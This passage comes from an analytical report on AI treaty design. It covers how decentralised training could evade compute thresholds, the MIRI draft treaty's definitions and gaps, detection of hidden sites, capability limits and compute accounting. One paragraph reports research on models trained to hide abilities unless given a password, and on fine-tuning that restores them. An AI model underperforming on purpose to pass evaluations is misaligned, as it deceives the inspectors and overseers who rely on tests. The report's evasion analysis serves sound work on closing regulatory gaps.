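| Llama 3.1-405B | 625 | 50 A100 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 | $441 million |
| GPT-5 | 2,880 | 16 H100 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 1.9 × 10^25 | $2.3 billion |
| 10^26 FLOP (SB 53) | 4,706 | 16 H100 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 2.1 × 10^25 | $3.8 billion |

The result in the first row depends more on a long training run than on DiLoCo. Scher and colleagues had already calculated that a single cluster of 16 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in two years, so a second one only provides some margin. Rahman says that six-month runs would still exceed the thresholds comfortably, but his two-site network would fall short, reaching only about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in that time. On the same figures, a developer who wanted to exceed the threshold in six months would need nine or ten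 sites, at a cost of eight or nine million dollars, which a state or a large company could easily afford.

The largest network in the table costs $3.8 billion and produces a model only as good as one from an ordinary run of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about the size of GPT-4's in 2023. These figures don't support Rahman's conclusion that decentralised training can produce models "as capable as current frontier models". He regards the quality adjustment as too harsh, because firms often train a smaller model on extra text to make it cheaper to run. But firms do this in moderation, while the largest network overtrains its model 51-fold.

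### How much the links matter

Rahman also varied the speed of the connections, keeping the target at 10^25 FLOP of useful compute.

| Connection | Sites | Chips per site | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 megabits per second | 3,082 | 16 GH200 | $2.8 billion |
| 30 megabits per second | 168 | 50 A100 | $119 million |
| 100 megabits per second | 34 | 16 GH200 | $31 million |
| 300 megabits per second | 23 | 16 H100 | $19 million |
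| 1 gigabit per second | 16 | 16 H100 | $13 million |

At 100 megabits per second, the network costs about three times as much as a single cluster that does the same job. The delay between sites hardly matters, because sending an update takes far longer than the signal takes to travel between them.

If a government could cap every internet connection at 10 megabits per second, decentralised training would become prohibitively expensive. Rahman rejects such a cap as politically unacceptable, since the average American household already downloads at 310 megabits per second and uploads at 57. The cap would also be easy to evade, because anyone who puts $900,000 of hardware in a building can afford a good connection.

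### How far to trust the results

Researchers have measured the main losses only in models with up to 16 billion parameters and up to 16 copies. Rahman extends their curves to models 10 to 300 times as large and to as many as 250 times the number of copies. The simulator's compression setting depends heavily on the Covenant run. The setting was originally 16-fold, and Rahman raised it to 150-fold when that run was published.

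The uncertainty is largest for the biggest networks. Under cautious assumptions about the loss from dividing one copy of the model among eight sites, the estimate of quality-adjusted compute at 2,000 sites falls by 49 per cent. Rahman also assumes that the developer has tens of trillions of tokens of good text, never needs to repeat any of it, and has all sites finish each round together. He expects late or broken machines to make little difference, because later methods can continue without them.

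The rows that matter most for the MIRI draft need much less extrapolation. Covenant has already shown that a 72-billion-parameter model can be trained over the internet, and the two-site network would train one with 91 billion. The finding that a few small sites can pass 10^24 FLOP is therefore fairly well supported, but the prices for 10^26 are rough guesses.

### Whether this defeats compute limits

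Some critics expected decentralised training to make compute thresholds unworkable. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an essay written soon after the 2024 veto of SB 1047, discusses proposals to make data centres check the identity of customers who rent enough computing power to train a large model. It argues that such a rule gives customers who want to stay anonymous "precise instructions" for avoiding it, since they can rent a smaller amount from each of several data centres and keep every order below the limit. The essay also points out that nearly everyone in AI research would gain from better decentralised training methods, because large firms struggle to find enough electricity in one place, universities have only small clusters, and Chinese developers face export controls.

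The essay noted what was still unknown at the time, including whether sites with different owners or different chips could share a training run. Covenant has since shown that sites with different owners can, and Rahman cites two projects that mixed types of hardware without making the model worse.

The essay's argument is strong against a limit on one facility or one customer, but much weaker against a cap on the total compute used to train a model, because splitting a run of 10^25 FLOP across 34 sites does not make it smaller. Splitting the run increases the amount counted toward the cap, because wasted operations count too. The chips in Rahman's 34-site network would perform about 2.7 × 10^25 operations to get 10^25 FLOP of useful compute.

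Rate caps are more vulnerable to distributed training. Ten clusters at the limit in *A Narrow Path* could together reach 10^27 FLOP in 116 days instead of the three years one would need, unless the rule counts clusters training the same model as a single cluster. The American reporting rule that followed Executive Order 14110 had a similar weakness. It covered clusters above 10^20 operations per second with links faster than 300 gigabits per second, so sites joined by slower links would not have counted as a cluster.

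### What the MIRI draft already forbids

Article II of the MIRI draft treats chips as one networked cluster if they are in the same place, if their machines have more than 25 gigabits per second of bandwidth between them, or if they are "networked to perform workloads together". A networked cluster that exceeds 16 H100-equivalents is a covered chip cluster.

Scher and colleagues chose 25 gigabits per second because hardly anyone outside a data centre has such a fast connection. Rahman's sites use a 250th of that speed, so the bandwidth test misses them. The wording on shared workloads, which was already in the 2025 text, still covers them, because two sites with 16 H100s each that train one model form a cluster of 32, however slow the link. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), which announced the amendment, acknowledges that the draft had always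 prohibited such training but adds that "forbidden things aren't necessarily enforceable".

Article V supports the definition with other rules besides its ban on breaking up clusters. Owners may keep smaller sets of chips outside declared facilities only if they do not network them into a covered cluster, move them between sites to defeat monitoring, or use them for prohibited training. A state also may not spread its chips across so many places that nobody can monitor them all. A training run above the Strict Threshold breaches Article IV wherever it takes place.

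So the gap in the MIRI draft is mainly in detection. The network in the first row of Rahman's table is plainly illegal, but an inspector who found one of its sites would see only 16 chips, a number anyone may own. The owner could deny that they were part of a larger network.

Developers can make exchanges between sites rarer until they are only merging separately trained models, which the word "networked" may not cover. A definition that covered all chips "used to train the same model" would settle this. The wording is also too broad in one respect. In volunteer projects such as Folding@home, people lend spare computing power for protein research, and their combined graphics cards could easily exceed 16 H100-equivalents. Read literally, Article V would require their owners to move those cards to a declared facility.

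Article IV also seems to assume that a run has one location. It requires American and Chinese inspectors to be present at "the training facility" before an approved run begins. A university consortium planning a lawful run like Covenant would not know whether it needed inspectors at one site or at twenty.

### The memory test

The November 2025 definition was based only on a cluster's computing speed. On 9 April 2026 MIRI added the test for accelerator memory, the fast memory attached to AI chips, with a limit of 1,280 gigabytes. The version published in conference proceedings in July includes the memory test.

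The case for the memory test comes from Rahman's simulator. A site with more memory can hold a larger model, which is less affected by averaging and needs less excess text. Fifty A100s are slightly slower than 16 H100s but have 4,000 gigabytes of memory, so they made an ideal site for evasion, and the old definition did not require anyone to register it. The memory test cuts the largest model an unregistered site can train from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. MIRI says this nearly doubles the cost of evasion and requires five times as many sites. Rahman puts the extra cost at roughly 50 per cent for a model trained with 10^25 FLOP.

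MIRI also overstates the amendment's effect by saying that it closes the loophole. Sixteen H100s hold exactly 1,280 gigabytes of memory, so sites of that size remain exempt. Rahman's two-site network for 10^24 FLOP uses such sites, as do his cheapest networks for 10^25 FLOP on connections of 300 megabits per second or faster, so the amendment does not affect them. It mainly hinders developers with slow connections. Rahman makes the more modest claim that it makes evasion more expensive and more complicated, which helps the other countermeasures.

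The amendment also left an inconsistency in Article V, which still describes a covered cluster by its computing capacity alone. Paragraph 2 allows chips below 16 H100-equivalents in capacity to remain outside declared facilities. An owner of 50 A100s could cite that paragraph against the definition in Article II. Deleting the explanation in brackets would remove the conflict.

### The ban on research into decentralised training

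Article VIII(1)(b) restricts research into "distributed or decentralized training methods that would enable ASI development outside of monitored facilities" (ASI is artificial superintelligence). The restriction could do a lot to limit large networks, where better methods would recover much of the lost compute. It does less to limit small networks, because the published methods already work well enough for them.

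The line between controlled and permitted research would also be hard to draw. Google and others have a legitimate reason to develop these methods, which is to link large data centres that cannot all get their electricity in one place. An Epoch AI study that Rahman cites outlined a 10-gigawatt network of 23 large data centres joined by 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre. Research on linking declared facilities would not obviously fall under the clause, yet the same algorithm could later run on hidden sites. The technical body would probably have to classify all such work as controlled research and review the results before publication.

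### Runs that cross borders

A firm in one country could train a forbidden model at ten sites in ten countries. Its home state would be in breach if it permitted the run, because Article IV obliges each party to stop any entity in its jurisdiction from carrying out such training. It is less clear whether the host states would be in breach. Article V makes each state responsible for covered clusters within its jurisdiction, but a host could argue that it has only 16 chips and that the cluster as a whole is not in any one country. The conditions on small sets of chips partly answer this argument, because an owner who networks the chips loses the exemption.

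The draft deals with shared responsibility better in Article VIII(4), which bans assisting prohibited research and makes every state involved responsible for its part. But that ban covers only research, and a forbidden training run may involve none. A matching ban in Article IV on hosting, funding or supplying any part of a forbidden run would remove the hosts' excuse.

States outside the treaty are a harder problem. Parties may not sell them AI chips without permission, which is denied by default under the draft. This limits new supplies but does not affect chips already in those states, where inspectors have no right of access. The parties would depend on satellites, intelligence and whatever pressure they could apply.

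A group outside the treaty could also rent computing power inside it. The draft allows this because large clusters are monitored anyway, though Scher and colleagues also mention banning it as an option. Monitoring each facility separately would not catch a customer who rented a modest share of ten of them, because inspectors would see ten ordinary jobs. They could connect the jobs if every operator had to declare the customer and the model being trained. Small providers, with 16 H100s or fewer, would not be monitored at all. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, only Al Ramiah's proposal and *A Narrow Path* would require compute providers to check who their customers are.

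### Finding the sites

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that as thresholds fall, the search for hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail, and that low-bandwidth training makes this search even harder. Their reasons are mostly about cooling and electricity.

A site with 10,000 H100s needs large cooling towers or chillers, which look out of place on such a small building. A site with 1,000 needs cooling equipment like that of a hospital or supermarket. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container with nothing unusual on the outside. Rahman's sites would each have about a sixth as many chips and draw around 16 kilowatts, about as much as two home chargers for electric cars.

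The estimate that satellites reliably detect data centres only above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, comes from a single open study. Its program recognised every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that intelligence agencies may do better, but they also think nobody can rule out sites with as many as 100,000 H100s if a state actively hides its facilities.

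Counting chips is the main alternative to looking for buildings. Epoch AI counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips but has not traced 4.5 million of them to an owning company. About 1.1 million of the untraced chips are in the total for China, and the other 3.4 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these chips, leaving around a million unaccounted for.

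Even Rahman's largest network would need only about 75,000 chips. The one for 10^25 FLOP would need 544, and the one for 10^24 would need 32. A register that covered 99.99 per cent of the world's chips would still omit about 2,000, enough for 126 sites. Chip tracking can therefore limit the size of a secret network, perhaps enough to prevent a run of 10^26 FLOP, but it can't realistically prevent one of 10^24.

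### Countermeasures

Rahman rates six measures by how well they would work against private groups and against states. He recommends the first four.

| Measure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | high | medium | low |
| Whistleblower programmes | high | low | very low |
| Memory test for clusters | medium | medium | low |
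| Challenge inspections | medium | medium | low |
| Limits on internet speed | high | low | extreme |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | very low | very low | medium |

The ratings are his own judgement. He rates traffic monitoring lowest because most traffic is encrypted and a training site would send no more data than many households do.

Whistleblowers threaten any operation that employs many people. Rahman would reward them on the model of the American securities regulator, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalty. MIRI argues that somebody would be bound to talk, because a secret network would have tens of thousands of sites, all with visiting technicians. Rahman's table suggests far fewer sites. Meta reported roughly one hardware failure per 50,000 chip-hours while training Llama 3.1-405B. At that rate, the 34-site network would suffer about 190 failures in two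 years, nearly two a week, which would keep a small team of technicians travelling. The two-site network would have about eleven, which a couple of trusted employees could handle.

Financial investigation has the same limitation. A private company would struggle to spend $441 million on AI hardware without leaving a trail. Investigators already know how to spot large payments split into small ones, but a purchase of $1.6 million is routine.

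Inspections at short notice could do more, because records or equipment at one site may lead inspectors to the others. From 2011, an arms control treaty allowed the United States and Russia to inspect each other's nuclear facilities 18 times a year. Rahman advises inspecting all the suspected sites at once, because training with the newest methods continues when a site drops out. The draft treaty may make such inspections difficult. Under Article III, the Executive Council approves challenge inspections and needs consensus for its proactive decisions. On that wording alone, the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory.

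In the longer term, chips could help enforce the rules. A chip could prove roughly where it is by answering signals from servers at known locations, because its reply can't travel faster than light. It could also be designed to stop working without a regularly renewed licence, or to block fast communication with chips outside an approved group. If many chips stopped reporting at once, that would be a warning. Today's chips lack these features, and engineers can't add them to most chips already in use. Rahman expects this gap to last as long as those chips do. Scher and colleagues put the typical life of an AI chip at only a few years, so a treaty that required the features in all new chips would gradually leave hidden networks with older and less reliable hardware.

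## 2025 to 2026: capability limits and general anti-circumvention clauses

Most repairs to a compute cap, such as adding up successive runs or treating linked sites as one cluster, block only one technique each, so developers can look for another that no rule names. Drafters can address this with two broader kinds of rule. A capability limit prohibits a model for what it can do, regardless of the chips, algorithms or data used to make it. An anti-circumvention clause is a general promise not to defeat the treaty's purpose by means that its specific rules leave out. Both cover far more than a compute cap, but someone has to judge whether a model is too capable, or whether a run that follows the specific rules still defeats the treaty's purpose. The drafters chose to count operations largely to avoid such disputes between states.

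### Limits worded by capability

*A Narrow Path* names particular abilities to ban. During a twenty-year moratorium, it would prohibit AI systems that improve other AI systems, and systems that can escape the environment in which they run. Developers would have to keep their models bounded and predictable, and make a valid safety case before deploying them. Inspectors can at least build a test for a named ability, for instance by checking whether a model can get out of a sealed computer network. The ban on improving other systems is harder to limit. Read literally, it would cover any model that finds a bug in a training program, and every teacher model used in distillation, because writing training text for a student model improves another AI.

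Aguirre defines artificial general intelligence as the combination of high autonomy (independence of action), high generality (breadth and adaptability) and high intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks), all at or above the level of the most capable people. He would allow powerful tools that lack the full combination. Developers of systems that have it would face strict liability, meaning they would pay for harm even if they took every precaution.

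Autonomy is the easiest of the three properties to add after training. A firm could train a general and highly intelligent model that only responds to instructions, and a customer could then write software that gives it goals and lets it act for days. Aguirre expects people to combine tools into larger systems under human oversight. Someone could also combine parts that each lack at least one of the properties into a system that has all three. The rule would therefore have to cover finished systems as well as models, and inspectors would have to check everyone who builds on a developer's work as well as the developer.

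In Article I of the MIRI draft, each party promises not to develop or deploy superintelligence (ASI), or seek to, "by any means". Scher and colleagues define superintelligence in Article II(2) as any AI so superhuman that it could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". The ban would cover a model produced by any route, including one that became dangerous through inference alone. But Article I bans earlier steps only if they "materially advance toward ASI as described in this Agreement", and the descriptions are in the articles on training, chips and research. A developer who complies with those articles can argue that Article I forbids nothing further until a model could destroy humanity.

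Article II(3) is more flexible. It defines dangerous AI activities as those that substantially increase the risk of someone creating a superintelligence, and the technical body may add to the list in Articles IV to IX. Credible information about such activities can justify a challenge inspection, and the draft protects whistleblowers who report them. But the draft does not separately prohibit these activities, so inspectors could investigate an ingenious but lawful project and still have no power to stop it.

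In the newest proposal, *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman call for limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, the main question would be whether people can still monitor the model. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes Altman calling the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot.

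A compute cap has to fall as algorithms improve, whereas Altman and Brockman expect their limits to rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Their 2026 essay also relies less on governments than OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* did in May 2023. The earlier document proposed an international authority over efforts above a certain threshold of capability or compute, while the essay relies on standards shared among laboratories. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the 2026 essay does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a laboratory that ignored it.

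### Finding out in time

The drafters resorted to counting operations because a capability limit applies to a model that already exists. If a developer tests a model at the end of a training run and finds that it exceeds the limit, the parameters are already in a file that someone could steal or refuse to delete.

Testing during a run helps because Article IV(2)(e) of the MIRI draft lets the technical body pause a run, or a whole class of runs, if monitoring "indicates worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". This is the closest the draft comes to a working capability limit. The technical body does not have to show that the model is a superintelligence or has any particular skill. But the power depends on monitoring, which starts at 10^22 FLOP. A pause also does not stop the developer from using the copy it already has, and it has no effect once the run is over.

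Inspectors get more warning when a model's abilities grow smoothly. They can notice a model becoming dangerous gradually over ten checkpoints, but a jump between two checkpoints would surprise them. Altman and Brockman's series of thresholds works best if growth is gradual. Scher and colleagues don't want to depend on gradual growth, and prefer a conservative limit on compute.

A rule can also restrict what developers do with a model after training. Diario TI reports that a few hours before OpenAI's essay appeared, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a law that would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor. The law would also let public agencies or licensed testers block training or deployment. The wait would give testers time, but it would not help if the model were dangerous in its first week. Martin and Kelly focus on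 the process of development and deployment, which they think states can constrain in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Auditors may find it easier to check a process than to measure an ability, but a developer can follow a sound process and still produce a model that is too capable.

### Tests that miss an ability

A failed test is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. A model that succeeds in 3 per cent of attempts at a forbidden task has about a 5 per cent chance (0.97^100) of failing 100 independent attempts in a row. Inspectors who see 100 failures therefore can't confidently rule out a success rate just under 3 per cent, and at that rate a user who made 1,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once. Inspectors would need about 3,000 failures in a row to show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000. Even at one in 1,000, a user who made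 1,000 attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

Developers can also deliberately make a model perform badly. In 2024, Teun van der Weij and colleagues trained models to hide particular abilities unless the user supplied a password. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues found that year that fine-tuning on a few good examples often restores such abilities. Inspectors therefore need access to the model's parameters, and the MIRI draft gives the technical body this access for monitored runs. Scher and colleagues also suggest that reviewers examine the training data for signs that a developer is preparing a model for a dangerous task, such as automating AI research. This would help against hidden abilities, but less when a model learns a dangerous skill from ordinary data.

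### Perplexity as a measure

Altman and Brockman propose a number as well. They call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ" and would use it alongside other evaluations. It measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of log p(correct token))

A model that always gave the correct next token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4. Lower is better.

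A limit on perplexity would account for much of the progress that makes a compute cap less effective. If better algorithms or data improve a model's predictions, its perplexity falls even if its training compute, measured in FLOP, stays the same.

A limit on perplexity would do much less about gains from post-training and inference, which a cap on training compute also undercounts. Diario TI reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at mathematics without improving its predictions of ordinary text, and may even make them worse. Distillation on a thousand worked solutions might also barely change perplexity.

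Pachocki has also said that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories. One reason is that they divide text into tokens differently. If one laboratory divides a passage into 1,300 tokens and reports a perplexity of 8, another that divides it into 1,000 tokens would report about 15 for an equally good model, because each of its tokens contains more text. The laboratories could agree to measure predictions per character, but they would also need a common test text that none of their models had seen in training. For now, OpenAI's figures come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

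Perplexity also offers no obvious way to compare models with people. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues reported in 2022 that even fairly small language models predicted the next token better than people did. A limit "relative to people" would therefore have to depend mostly on the other evaluations, which the essay does not specify.

### A definition nobody can test safely

Inspectors can't directly test whether a model could destroy humanity, so they would have to infer it from partial tests of skills such as hacking, persuasion and biology. The answer would also depend on the model's circumstances. A million copies with access to laboratories might succeed where a single copy on a sealed computer could not, and better defences against epidemics might also change the answer. Two governments could therefore agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the model was a superintelligence.

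Scher and colleagues supplement the definition with a presumption in Article II(2)(a), which lets parties infer a forbidden aim from a breach of the training limits. They also ban earlier steps because nobody knows where the point of no return lies. The Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons covers only lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. They consider such wording too weak for their purpose because someone might create a superintelligence by accident. This is a good answer to the charge that the definition is unusable. But the ban then depends mostly on the numerical limits, and a developer who circumvents those limits without breaching them does not trigger the presumption.

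### Where the presumption stops

The presumption in Article II(2)(a) applies when two conditions are both met: the technical body has not explicitly authorised the development, and the development violates the limits in Article IV. Without the presumption, a government that accuses a firm of seeking superintelligence has to prove the firm's intent, and the firm can say that it wanted a better programming assistant.

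Developers who stack lawful runs above the Monitored Threshold meet neither condition, because each run stays within its limit and inspectors have approved it in writing. Nobody has authorised runs below that threshold, but they still violate no limit.

The draft has stronger general wording in other articles. Article V bans breaking up clusters to evade the rules, and it also forbids any change that causes a covered cluster to stop counting as one, whatever the owner's motive. The opening words of Article VIII are similarly broad about research, but Article IV has no equivalent for training. Drafters could adapt Article V's wording to say that parties may not divide or relabel training to evade a limit, or to cause training that would have exceeded a limit to fall below it. This would cover split runs and probably planned stacks, but not a teacher model's compute, which the draft does not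 count.

### General clauses in other treaties

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the SALT II strategic arms treaty in 1979. Article XII was a general clause in which each promised not to circumvent the treaty "through any other state or states, or in any other manner". NATO governments worried that the clause would stop the United States from sharing cruise missile technology with them. Within weeks of the signing, the United States told them that the clause only made explicit a duty that every party to a treaty already has, and that it would not affect existing cooperation. The Senate never approved the treaty, and no court ever ruled on what "in any other manner" covered.

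The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties already requires states to perform their treaties in good faith (Article 26) and to interpret the terms in light of a treaty's object and purpose (Article 31). China is a party to the Convention, while the United States is not but accepts much of it as customary law. These rules would help a lawyer argue that ten training rounds planned together are one run, since that reading serves the purpose of the MIRI draft. They would help much less against the draft's Article IV(3), which expressly permits small runs without oversight. The International Court of Justice said in a 1988 case between Nicaragua and Honduras that good faith does not by itself create an obligation where none would otherwise exist.

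The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a stronger rule, called the general purpose criterion. It treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. The Convention also lists particular chemicals, but the lists mainly determine what states must declare and what inspectors check. Chlorine is unlisted because industry uses so much of it, but filling a bomb with it still breaks the Convention. The Novichok nerve agents that attackers used in Salisbury, England, in 2018 were not listed until 2019, but the Convention already banned their use as weapons.

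Scher and colleagues borrow the Convention's challenge inspections and much of its dispute procedure, but not this criterion. An AI version of the criterion would prohibit training unless the developer had a permitted purpose and the amount of training was consistent with that purpose. The FLOP thresholds would still determine what a firm had to report, but a training run below them could be illegal.

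Such a rule would work less well than it does for chemicals, because a large stock of a nerve agent with no civilian use reveals its owner's intention, while a general-purpose model has many legitimate uses. A test of intention also misses developers who create something dangerous by accident. The quantity of training could still be informative. If a firm says it is adapting a model to answer questions about insurance, but trains it ten times as much as competitors do for the same job, an inspector has reason to ask why.

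### Warships built to the limit

Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for setting limits below existing levels, because it made naval powers scrap dozens of large warships. The precedent is less encouraging for cruisers, because the treaty limited each one to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns but did not limit their number. Most earlier cruisers had been smaller, but after the treaty navies built dozens at or close to the maximum.

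The MIRI draft likewise limits each training run but not the total across runs. The United States, Britain and Japan eventually fixed the naval problem in London in 1930, when they agreed to cap the combined tonnage of each navy's cruisers.

Japan also took advantage of a definition in the Washington Treaty, which counted only ships of more than 10,000 tons as aircraft carriers. It designed the *Ryūjō* at about 8,000 tons to keep it outside the carrier quota, but the London treaty removed the lower bound while the ship was still under construction. Japan then built the Mogami class with 6.1-inch guns, so the ships counted as light cruisers, and replaced the guns with eight-inch ones after leaving the treaty system. A party to an AI treaty could similarly use small, lawful training runs to prepare for a large run that it would carry out after withdrawing.

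Navies generally accepted ships built to the limit as lawful, and CSET accepted Nvidia's A800 as lawful too. A government would therefore struggle to persuade anyone that a run of 9.9 × 10^22 FLOP is circumvention merely because it falls just under a limit of 10^23. If drafters want to prohibit a series of such runs, they need to do so expressly.

### One model made of lawful runs

In the earlier example, a firm trains DeepSeek-V3 further in ten rounds of 9.9 × 10^22 FLOP each. Suppose DeepSeek-R1 writes the training text for each round. By the standard estimates, writing the text takes a third as much compute as training on it, and the MIRI draft does not count the compute used for writing. Suppose also that the final model can do much of an AI researcher's work, but no test suggests that it could destroy humanity.

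The table applies the clauses to this model. For the last two rows, it assumes that the parties have added such a clause to the MIRI draft.

| Clause | Does it cover the model? | Who decides? |
|---|---|---|
| *A Narrow Path*, ban on AI that improves AI | Yes, if tests show the ability | National regulator |
| Aguirre, combination of three properties | Perhaps, but it brings strict liability rather than a ban | Courts |
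| OpenAI, limits relative to people | Unclear, since perplexity might barely change | Not specified |
| MIRI draft, Article I | Probably not | Executive Council |
| MIRI draft, Article II(2)(a) | No | Executive Council |
| MIRI draft, Article IV(2)(e) | Yes, while a monitored round is under way | Technical body, subject to veto |
| Clause like SALT II, Article XII | Arguably | Executive Council |
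| Criterion like the Chemical Weapons Convention's | Yes, if the training exceeds what its stated purpose needs | Executive Council |

The best protection is still the inspectors' power to refuse a round. If the firm instead used a hundred rounds of just under 10^22 FLOP each, the inspectors would lose that power and Article IV(2)(e) would probably not apply either, leaving only the broadest clauses. An explicit limit on models that can automate AI research would settle the case more clearly than a general promise, but only if someone tested the model.

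### Who decides, and who can block the decision

A monitored run cannot start if the two governments disagree, but either government can end a pause, because each member of the Executive Council can veto the technical body's decisions. The United States could therefore lift a pause on an American firm's run, and China could do the same for a Chinese firm.

Article XI deals with disputes. A government that suspects a problem notifies the other party, which must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and give an explanation within five days. If that doesn't resolve the matter, the Executive Council can ask the technical body for evidence and recommendations. If the Council finds a violation, it can require closer monitoring, make the offender give up hardware, or call for sanctions. A party may raise an "ambiguous situation", but the Council can use these powers only if it finds a violation,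 and circumvention is by definition not a violation.

A finding of violation also probably needs consensus, which the draft requires for all "proactive" Council decisions without defining the word. The Council has only two members, so either could block a finding against itself or a friendly state. Scher and colleagues defend consensus because it makes the agreement hard to weaken under short-term pressure, and because neither power is likely to let the other decide on its own. But consensus also makes the agreement just as hard to tighten when developers find a gap.

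The draft takes some of its wording on verification from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which shows how two powers can disagree over how a treaty applies to new technology. The treaty banned the development and testing of space-based missile defences. In 1985 the Reagan administration announced that this ban did not cover systems based on new physical principles, such as lasers, which it wanted to develop. The Soviet Union and several American senators disagreed. The treaty's joint commission could not impose an answer on either government, and the United States did not return to the stricter reading until 1993, under another president.

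Inspections are harder to block under the Chemical Weapons Convention than under the MIRI draft. The Convention's 41-member council can stop a challenge inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. The MIRI draft requires every Council member to consent before an inspection goes ahead.

Excluding the accused government from the vote would not help in a council of two, because its rival would be the only judge. The World Trade Organization might be a better model. It adopts the reports of its dispute panels unless all members, including the winner, agree to reject them. Under a similar rule, the technical body's finding would stand unless both governments overturned it. Either government might refuse to sign on those terms, since it could no longer protect its own firms from a mistaken finding.

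If the Council deadlocks, a government with credible evidence of a violation aimed at superintelligence could still act alone under Article XII, using force as a last resort. The Council reviews such actions only afterwards, and the government that acted could block a finding against itself. A vague anti-circumvention clause would make it easier for governments to claim a violation and use that claim to justify force. Drafters could avoid this by limiting the remedy for circumvention to a pause and a duty to negotiate. A government could also withdraw from the agreement, which requires 12 months' notice according to MIRI. During that time, it must cooperate with steps to ensure that it cannot pursue superintelligence.

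### Enforcement inside China

*A Narrow Path* assigns much of the judgement about capabilities to national regulators with "adequate independence from political decision-making". These regulators could shut down projects, revoke licences and prosecute individuals, and in extreme cases dissolve companies and auction their assets. In a red-team exercise to find ways the plan could fail, critics questioned whether such regulators could exist in China, arguing that regulators there face pressure from central and local government as well as from companies. They argued that a regulator might start by overlooking a small omission in a report and end up ignoring a dangerous project.

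Local officials may also protect a successful laboratory because it brings investment and prestige. The critics compare this with China's campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, when local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect their industries. The situation improved only after the central government sent its own inspectors. In one of the critics' scenarios, a laboratory trains several pieces of a model below the threshold, passes an audit based on its internal paperwork, and then merges the pieces into a much more capable system.

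Political pressure probably weakens capability limits more than compute limits. A regulator who wants to please a laboratory can choose an easier test or stop testing early, and still report the results truthfully. To hide excess compute, the regulator would have to falsify a number that foreign inspectors might be able to check against the hardware.

The critics recommend demanding competence and verifiability instead of independence. They point to China's civil nuclear industry, where the International Atomic Energy Agency conducts inspections alongside Chinese agencies that belong to Party-led ministries. That arrangement would suit the MIRI draft better than *A Narrow Path*, because the MIRI draft already includes foreign inspectors. The arrangement would not keep a government in a treaty it no longer wanted, and the critics expect China to have less reason to comply as it learns to make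 its own advanced chips. By the same reasoning, they say the United States already has less to lose by leaving, and they suggest that Washington and the leading AI companies may currently be the greater obstacle to an agreement.

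## 2026: accounting for all compute instead of capping training runs

Caps on single training runs leave gaps, and capability limits depend on judgements that governments may never agree on. In 2026 several researchers proposed measuring a company's whole use of compute instead. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies record everything their chips do, work out how much of it makes AI more capable, and move part of that share to other uses, mainly serving customers. This proposal and the related ones are plans for companies, for American regulation, or for a slowdown agreed between the United States and China, and none is a treaty text.

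### How the account works

The basic unit is the GPU-hour, one AI chip running for one hour. For every job, a company logs the GPU-hours, the type of chip, the time and the user. The entry for a research job also includes its code and datasets, and identifies any other jobs or AI agents the job started. The entry for an inference job includes the model, how much text the job processed, and whether the output is used in training.

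The company then converts all the hours into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. AI classifiers and human reviewers decide which jobs are capabilities work. Dean and Larsen count anything that helps capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also helps safety. This covers experiments on algorithms and data, generating and filtering data, training stronger models, and any internal use of models for these purposes. The company also estimates how much of its compute is idle because of spare machines, downtime or new racks not yet in use.

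The table shows their example of a company that has not slowed down.

| Use of compute | Share |
|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% |
| Answers to customers that feed into training | 2% |
| Other service to customers | 19% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

The first two rows are capabilities work and add up to 66 per cent. In the example with pacing, that share falls to 20 per cent and serving customers takes 51 per cent, leaving 29 per cent for everything else.

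The company would publish its figures, perhaps every two weeks, and a third-party auditor would verify them. Along with them, the company would publish its chip conversion ratios, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. Dean and Larsen suggest publishing the figures first in the safety frameworks that companies release under California's SB 53, and later in financial disclosures or another channel where false statements bring real liability. They expect executives who face such liability to check their own companies more carefully.

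Each report would also describe perhaps 30 projects that the company does not class as capabilities research, which it would pick at random in proportion to their compute. If a tenth of the compute in that category really goes to capabilities research, there is only a 4 per cent chance that the sample includes none of it (0.9^30). If a fiftieth does, the chance is 55 per cent for one report but less than 3 per cent for six in a row. Someone would still have to recognise the misclassified work from the company's own description.

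### Why splitting a run no longer helps

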